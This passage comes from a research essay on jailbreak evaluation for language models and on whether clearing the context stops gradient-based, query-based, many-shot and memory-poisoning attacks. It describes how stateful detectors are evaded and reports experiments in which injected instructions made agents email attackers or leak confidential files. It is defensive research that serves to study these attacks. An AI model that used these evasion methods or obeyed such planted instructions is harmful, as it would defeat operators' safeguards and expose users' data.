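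Their tests also show why a defender should read the replies to harmless requests. Refusals of difficult but harmless requests rose by at most 7.7 points on the main test, though by 12.8 points for Vicuna on another. None of the replies to harmless requests turned into gibberish, whereas 77 percent did with circuit breakers on Llama-3-8B. A test that counts only refusals would have missed this.

*Snare* reports that suffixes optimized on its defended models failed even on those models. The models may resist such suffixes, or the training may hide the gradients an attacker would need to find better ones. A failed gradient attack is consistent with both explanations, so a test would also need attacks that search without gradients.

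### What to report

A sound test first states whether the attacker has the weights, the system prompt, the details of the defence, and any score from a detector. Technical details also affect the measured success rate. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) ran greedy coordinate gradient on Llama-3.1-8B with several reasonable choices of prompt format, numerical precision and permitted tokens. Success ranged from 71 to 85 percent with a system prompt, and was 47 percent without one.

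Researchers should report how much computation an attack used alongside its success rate. By default, greedy coordinate gradient uses about 256,000 forward passes per request, but Beyer and colleagues found that it often succeeds with far fewer. One defence could look stronger than another only because its test stopped earlier, so they recommend comparing results at the same amount of computation.

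The choice of judge can change the measured success rate as much as the choice of attack. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) reports success rates of 16.8 percent for Llama-3-8B and 40.8 percent for Llama-3.1-8B with a rule-based judge. With a judge that assessed the content of the replies, the rates were 17.2 and 18.4 percent, so the apparent gap between the models came from the rule-based judge's errors. Beyer and colleagues compared two popular judges on more than five million replies and found differences of up to 25 percent for particular attacks. They recommend using more than one judge and checking about 100 replies by hand.

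Such mistakes add up when an attack has many attempts. If a judge wrongly marks 1 percent of harmless replies as harmful, and its mistakes are independent, an attack with 500 attempts has a 99 percent chance of at least one false success. Testers should therefore report how many replies each attack could submit to the judge.

Beyer and colleagues also want researchers to report how often a defended model refuses harmless requests, because a model that refuses everything would have a perfect safety score. Knowledge tests such as MMLU can't replace this measurement, and neither can a handful of easy requests.

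The tester should also plot the success rate against the number of attack steps, adding steps until the rate levels off. The plot should show the result at each step rather than the best result so far, which can't fall as steps are added. A fall usually points to a poor step size or a misleading gradient. In Ciosek and colleagues' embedding attacks on Qwen3-4B, extra steps lowered success with predicted gradients but raised it with exact ones, so the fall came from the attack and not from any resistance in the model. A curve that rises and then levels off is more reassuring but doesn't prove that the model is robust.

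## Does clearing the context between evaluations stop these attacks?

The defences tested so far retrain the model, filter its input or change the input at random. Context clearing is simpler. The operator starts each evaluation with an empty or fixed context, so nothing from earlier evaluations remains. An evaluation can be any single task, such as answering a request or grading a document. The case for clearing as a defence against gradient-based attacks goes like this:

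1. Gradient-based attacks need access to model state.
2. Clearing the context removes model state.
3. So the attacks fail once the operator clears the context.

The argument is invalid because "model state" means the weights in step 1 and the context in step 2. An attacker needs the weights to compute an exact gradient, but clearing the context doesn't change the weights. Using one meaning throughout would make step 2 false if "state" means the weights, or step 1 false if it means whatever remains from earlier conversations.

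The formula for the gradient shows the same thing. If c is the context around the attacker's input x, the attacker follows

∇_x L(θ, c, x, y)

Clearing the context replaces c with a fixed context c₀. Anyone who has the weights θ and knows c₀ can then compute the gradient ∇_x L(θ, c₀, x, y).

There appears to be no published test of this argument, so the evidence has to come from how the attacks work and from experiments designed for other purposes. Although the argument is invalid, clearing the context does stop some attackers. Whether it works depends on what the attacker has access to and how they prepare the attack.

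### An attacker with a copy of the weights

In the word scorer, this attacker runs the four steps of projected gradient descent on their own computer, reaches (1, −1), and sends the result once. Even if the operator clears the context just before, the margin is still −0.5 and the scorer still outputs "positive". An attacker who has to send text would send word B, which has a margin of −0.25. Neither attacker sent any earlier queries for the operator to erase.

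Clearing the context can even make this attack easier. Suppose text left over from earlier evaluations shifts the margin by up to 0.1 in either direction. The point (1, −1) and word B would still succeed, but Carlini and Wagner's shortest perturbation, at (0.72, −0.26), lies at the boundary, so a small upward shift would make it fail. An attacker who doesn't know the leftover text would have to set κ to at least 0.1, which lengthens the perturbation from 0.77 to 0.89. If the operator always clears the context, the attacker can use the shorter perturbation.

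Experiments from 2026 suggest that clearing the context does not stop these attacks, because the attacked models saw each prompt in a fresh context. In the greedy coordinate gradient tests by Ciosek and colleagues, the model's whole input was the request followed by the adversarial suffix, and every attack started from the same filler tokens. The success rates they reported therefore already include the effect of clearing the context. In the version with predicted gradients, the predictor carried information from one prompt to another, but the team had fitted it in advance to 16,640 recorded examples and stored it outside the attacked model, where clearing the context would not affect it.

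The input in *Claudini* consisted of a system prompt, a chat template, a request and a suffix. In its comparison of 33 attacks on random targets, the model received no context apart from the suffix.

The same paper also had AI agents write and revise attack programs, then tested the best ones on GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B. This open model from OpenAI reads a safety policy and a message, and labels the message safe or unsafe. It therefore resembles the situation in which context clearing sounds most promising, where a model judges one item at a time. The best program succeeded on 80 percent of 40 harmful requests, compared with 47.5 percent for the best existing attack. (With 40 requests, the true rate could be anywhere from about 65 to 90 percent.)

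A second target, Meta-SecAlign-70B, was trained to ignore instructions hidden in untrusted text. Each test combined one ordinary instruction with one adversarial passage. The best programs succeeded in all 50 tests, while the best existing attack, even after automatic tuning, succeeded in 82 percent.

These results show that clearing the context is not enough to stop an attacker who has the model's weights. Neither team ran the same attacks with earlier prompts left in place, so the results don't show whether clearing raises or lowers the success rate.

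Many attacks also still work on models trained to handle their context more carefully. *Context-Aware Hierarchical Learning* (2025) describes a defence based on the structure of the context, but greedy coordinate gradient still succeeded against it 37.0 percent of the time, compared with 38.5 to 79.3 percent for three alternatives. The paper notes that the attack builds its suffix directly from the model's weights, which limits what such training can achieve.

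### An attacker with a surrogate model

An attacker without the target's weights can prepare a prompt on another model and send the target only the finished text. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, call this a zero-query attack, because the preparation involves no queries to the target. Clearing the target's context beforehand doesn't stop the attack, since none of the preparation is stored there.

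The attack can still fail if the prompt doesn't transfer to the target. Transfer rates in earlier experiments ranged from about 1 to 88 percent. A defender can lower these rates by changing the target's weights, as salting does, but clearing the context does not change the weights.

If clearing has any effect here, it probably helps the attacker, who can put the surrogate in the same empty context as the target. Without clearing, the attacker would have to guess at text left over from other people's requests. A secret system prompt would still hinder the attacker if the operator restores it after each clearing, but that protection comes from the prompt's secrecy.

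### An attacker who can only send queries

Clearing the context helps an attacker who has no weights or surrogate but can still estimate slopes by finite differences, as in the earlier example with a step of 0.01. Suppose leftover context shifts each measured margin by up to 0.1 in either direction. If the two measurements behind a slope shift in opposite directions, their difference could be wrong by up to 0.2. Dividing by the step gives an error of up to 20 in a slope whose true size is 0.6. Clearing the context removes this error.

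Leftover context therefore acts like a weak randomized defence, which the attacker can overcome by averaging. If the shifts are independent and evenly spread between −0.1 and 0.1, the attacker needs about 740 pairs of queries to reduce the typical error in one slope to 0.3. In a clean context, one pair is enough. (If the leftover text is the same for both queries in a pair and shifts both margins equally, the error cancels without any averaging.)

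The attacker could also take a larger step. With a step of 1, the error is at most 0.2, so the estimated slope would at least have the right sign. A step that large would be less reliable on a real network.

An attacker who swaps whole words has less trouble with the noise. Word B's margin is 0.39 below the next lowest, so it still ranks as the best choice after shifts of up to 0.1. Words A and D are only 0.1 apart and could change places in the ranking. In a search that takes many small improvements, the attacker would need extra queries because of such mistakes.

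Clearing also leaves the attacker's own records alone, so the target doesn't have to remember a query for the attacker to learn from it.

### Keeping a record of queries

The operator can make better use of the queries by recording them. Stateful detection looks for the series of similar inputs that an attacker sends while searching for an adversarial one. In the system that Chen and colleagues built for image classifiers, a separate network E turns each image into a short vector, so that images that look alike get similar vectors. For each new query x, the detector finds the k most similar earlier queries from the same user and calculates the average distance to them:

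D(x) = (1/k) Σ_i ‖E(x) − E(x_i)‖₂

If this distance is below a threshold, the operator can cancel the account. Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that if someone sent all the ordinary training images in random order, only 0.1 percent would cause an alarm. They scored each attack by the number of accounts the attacker would lose.

Such a detector would easily catch the finite-difference attack on the word scorer. The attacker's three queries are at (0, 0), (0.01, 0) and (0, 0.01), so the third is on average 0.012 from the other two. The five words in the example, including the original, are all at least 0.5 apart, so a threshold of 0.1 would separate the attack from ordinary use.

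The method depends on the weights being secret. Chen and colleagues say it isn't feasible against an attacker who has them, because the defender can't see what the attacker computes offline. They also say it can't detect zero-query attacks, and they suggest combining it with training against transferred inputs.

"Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks" tests its own detector against an evasion method called query blinding. The attacker transforms each image before sending it, for instance by rotating it, and uses the replies to infer how the classifier would have labelled the original. The detector withstood this method, but later attacks evaded it more successfully.

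Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, found that a detector's rejections reveal how it works. Their attack first sends queries at different spacings to measure how close two can be without causing a rejection. It then searches for an adversarial example with queries that are far enough apart, replacing any that the detector still rejects. The best versions of the attack raised the success rate from near zero to almost 100 percent against four detectors, including that of Chen and colleagues.

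Developers then built detectors that appeared to stop this attack completely. Ali, Azad and colleagues tested three of them in *On Evaluating Stateful Defence Models against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* and found weaknesses in all three. Their attack inserts the centre of the target image into a different background image for each query, so that the queries look unrelated, and restores the original border at the end. Against a detector called AdvQDet, it succeeded on 39 percent of images when each pixel could change by up to 0.05, the limit in AdvQDet's original tests. It succeeded on 54 percent with a limit of 0.07 and 75.5 percent with a limit of 0.09. The 75.5 percent figure came from 22 runs with different random starts, so a single run would have succeeded on fewer images.

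A detector also can't keep every query forever. Feng and colleagues describe one called Blacklight, which resets its log once a day. It keeps a single log for all users because fake accounts are cheap. Blacklight's developers estimated that an attacker who waited for each reset would need about three years to finish the fastest attack. Ali and colleagues point out that an attacker could instead stop at the first detection, wait for the log to reset and start again from a new random point. Earlier tests of the three newer detectors had not included such restarts.

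Catching more attacks also means more false alarms. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, explain this with a simple detector that rounds every coordinate to the nearest whole number and raises an alarm when two queries round to the same point. Suppose the original input is exactly at such a point and the attacker adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation β to each of its d coordinates. The new query rounds back to the original with probability

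(2Φ(0.5/β) − 1)^d

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For an image with 3,072 coordinates, this is 99.8 percent when β is 0.1 and practically zero when β is 0.2. (The bound in the paper is looser, because it uses the probability that every coordinate rounds differently, although one is enough to avoid the alarm.)

The attacker can therefore avoid detection by spacing the queries farther apart and accepting less accurate gradient estimates. The defender can respond by rounding more coarsely, but then more ordinary inputs round to the same point. In tests of two detectors on two image datasets, Hooda and colleagues found that a higher detection rate always came with more false alarms.

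Nearly all of this evidence is about images. Stateful detection might suit text, since an attack that swaps one token at a time sends a long series of almost identical prompts. But people also resend a prompt after changing a word or two, so false alarms could be a bigger problem than with images.

An operator can use stateful detection and context clearing together. The log of past queries is a separate database that the model never reads, so the operator can clear the model's context before every query and still compare each query with the log. An operator that also cleared the log could no longer compare new queries with the attacker's earlier ones.

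### An attacker who builds up influence

Clearing the context helps most against an attacker who uses earlier text to change how the model treats later text. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) studies attackers who fill the context with harmful examples over many turns. It gives a proof that processing these examples has the same effect as fine-tuning the model on harmful data by gradient descent. But the attacker computes no gradient, and the weights don't change. The effect lasts only while the examples are in the context, so clearing it removes the effect.

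Clearing the context only stops an attacker's influence from carrying over between evaluations. If one evaluation is a whole conversation, the attacker can still build up influence within it. An operator could clear the context after every message, but then the chatbot couldn't answer follow-up questions, and an attacker could still put all the harmful examples in a single long message.

Clearing the context also removes perturbations to the activations of earlier tokens, provided the operator discards the attention cache as well as the text. *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations* (2023) showed that changing the activations of the first tokens in a context could control what several open models produced later. The attack stayed about equally strong until roughly 100 tokens separated the changed tokens from the target, and then weakened with the logarithm of the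 distance. A perturbation left in the cache could therefore affect text well after where the attacker inserted it. But someone who can write to the cache probably controls the computer that runs the model, and could insert the perturbation again after the cache is cleared.

Many AI agents also have a memory outside the context, where they save facts for later conversations. Leong (2026), in *Injection-Execution Dissociation*, tested whether an attacker could use this memory to influence a later conversation. The attacker added documents containing a false instruction to those the agent could search. In the first of four sessions, the agent found the instruction and saved it. Two ordinary sessions followed, and in the fourth the agent had to draft an email. The attack succeeded if the agent emailed the attacker or passed a confidential document to anyone else without permission.

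The test program wiped the conversation history between sessions in every run, but the attack still succeeded in 99.6 percent of runs on seven models when the agent had no other defence. When Leong also removed the tool that reads saved facts, the success rate on these models fell to zero.

| Models | Tool for reading memory | Success rate (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Seven models run locally | available | 99.6 |
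| Seven models run locally | removed | 0 |
| Mistral Large 3 | removed | 97.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | removed | 55 |
| GLM-5 | removed | 32.5 |

Despite the missing tool, the last three models, which ran on Amazon's servers, found the instruction again in the original documents. An operator who wants a fresh start therefore has to clear the conversation, isolate the memory, and remove malicious documents.

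The local tests covered nine models, but the table omits two whose results changed when Leong repeated the tests later. Each rate in the table comes from 40 runs per model. The local runs used settings that make a model's output nearly deterministic, so they show that each model's result was stable rather than how common it would be across models. Leong had also chosen the local models because they were vulnerable in earlier tests.

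Saved memory was probably enough by itself for the attack to succeed. In 1,480 of the 2,520 attack runs on local models, the agent searched the documents again during one of the ordinary sessions and could have seen the instruction a second time, so some of the successes may not have depended on memory. But the attack succeeded about equally often in runs without such a search.

Leong ran the same kind of attack on 29 commercial models in October 2026. Seven of them sent the email to the attacker in at least nine of ten runs, 11 did so in some runs, and 11 never did. The models that never did may still be vulnerable, because the user had asked only for a draft. When Leong supplied the content of the email and asked three of these models to send it, the attack succeeded in all 20 runs on one model, 6 of 20 on another, and 5 of 20 on the third.

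These experiments show that an instruction can survive when the context is cleared if the agent has saved it somewhere else. They do not measure how much clearing helped, because the agent did not keep its conversation history in any run. They also do not test gradient-based attacks, since the attacker used ordinary written instructions.

### What clearing protects and what it costs

Context clearing is still good practice when a model judges many separate items. Suppose a model grades a batch of reviews in one long context, and one review contains text that lowers the margin of every later review by 0.6. The soup review would then have a margin of −0.1 instead of 0.5, and the model would label it "positive" even though nobody had changed its wording. If the operator clears the context between reviews, the margin stays at 0.5. Clearing does not help with a review that contains word B, because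 the model has to read that word to grade the review.

However, a model that sees each message alone can't notice a harmful plan that develops over several messages. In *Cognitive Firewall*, Guida, Shikhhamzayev and colleagues (2026) describe attacks that start with a harmless question and escalate gradually, and others that divide a forbidden task into harmless-looking parts. They built a safeguard in which a separate model reads the whole conversation, and compared it with safeguards that check one message at a time. The table shows the success rates, in percent, of two kinds of multi-turn attack, with 50 attacks of each kind.

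| Safeguard | What it reads | Crescendo attacks | SafeMT attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | nothing | 10 | 30 |
| Llama Guard 3 | single messages | 0 | 36 |
| ShieldGemma | single messages | 0 | 22 |
| Granite Guardian | single messages | 0 | 20 |
| THRD-style | whole conversation | 0 | 20 |
| TCA-style | whole conversation | 6 | 24 |
| Cognitive Firewall | whole conversation | 0 | 2 |

The Cognitive Firewall did far better than the rest on the SafeMT attacks, but its access to the conversation history may not be the main reason. The two simpler safeguards that read the whole conversation did about as well as ShieldGemma and Granite Guardian, which read single messages. On the Crescendo attacks, which escalate gradually, all three single-message safeguards stopped every attempt. The Cognitive Firewall also checks the purpose of each request, any authority the user claims, and the reply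 itself, which may explain much of its advantage.

The figures come from single runs, and each attack counts for two percentage points. Llama Guard's rate of 36 percent is worse than the rate with no safeguard, but only by three attacks. The evidence that a judge needs the history is therefore weaker than the argument for it. The argument is still persuasive because, if every message looks harmless by itself, a judge can only see the plan by reading several of them.

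An operator can give the model that does the work an empty context for each evaluation and have a separate monitor read the stored conversation. The monitor then reads text that the attacker wrote, so it needs its own defences against adversarial inputs.

### An experiment that would settle the claim

A direct test would compare each kind of attacker with the context cleared and with it kept, using the same attack, model, requests, judge and computing budget in both conditions. The table lists the results predicted from how the attacks work.

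| Attacker | What to measure | Expected effect of clearing |
|---|---|---|
| Has the weights | success rate | little change, perhaps a slight rise |
| Has a surrogate | success rate | little change, perhaps a slight rise |
| Can only send queries | queries per success | fewer queries |
| Builds up influence in the context | success rate on the final request | a large fall |
| Uses saved memory | success rate on the final request | little change unless the operator also isolates the memory |

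Tests that keep the context should sometimes include only ordinary earlier requests, to measure the random interference that clearing removes, and sometimes include text from the attacker, to measure the deliberate influence it removes. The attacker should know which condition applies and be able to adapt. For example, when the context is kept, an attacker with the weights could minimize the average loss over many likely contexts.

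The researchers should also send every request without an attack in both conditions, because leftover text alone might make the model more or less willing to refuse. If about half of the attacks succeed, each condition needs roughly 400 requests for an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of ten percentage points. For the attacker who uses saved memory, the researchers should clear the conversation alone, then the conversation and the memory, and finally the documents as well.

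Ciosek and colleagues have in effect tested whether clearing the context neutralizes gradient-based attacks when the attacker has the model's weights. On Qwen2.5-3B, with each HarmBench request in a fresh context, the optimized prompts succeeded about eight times as often as prompts with random tokens added. If clearing neutralized the attacks, the optimized prompts should have worked no better than the random ones.
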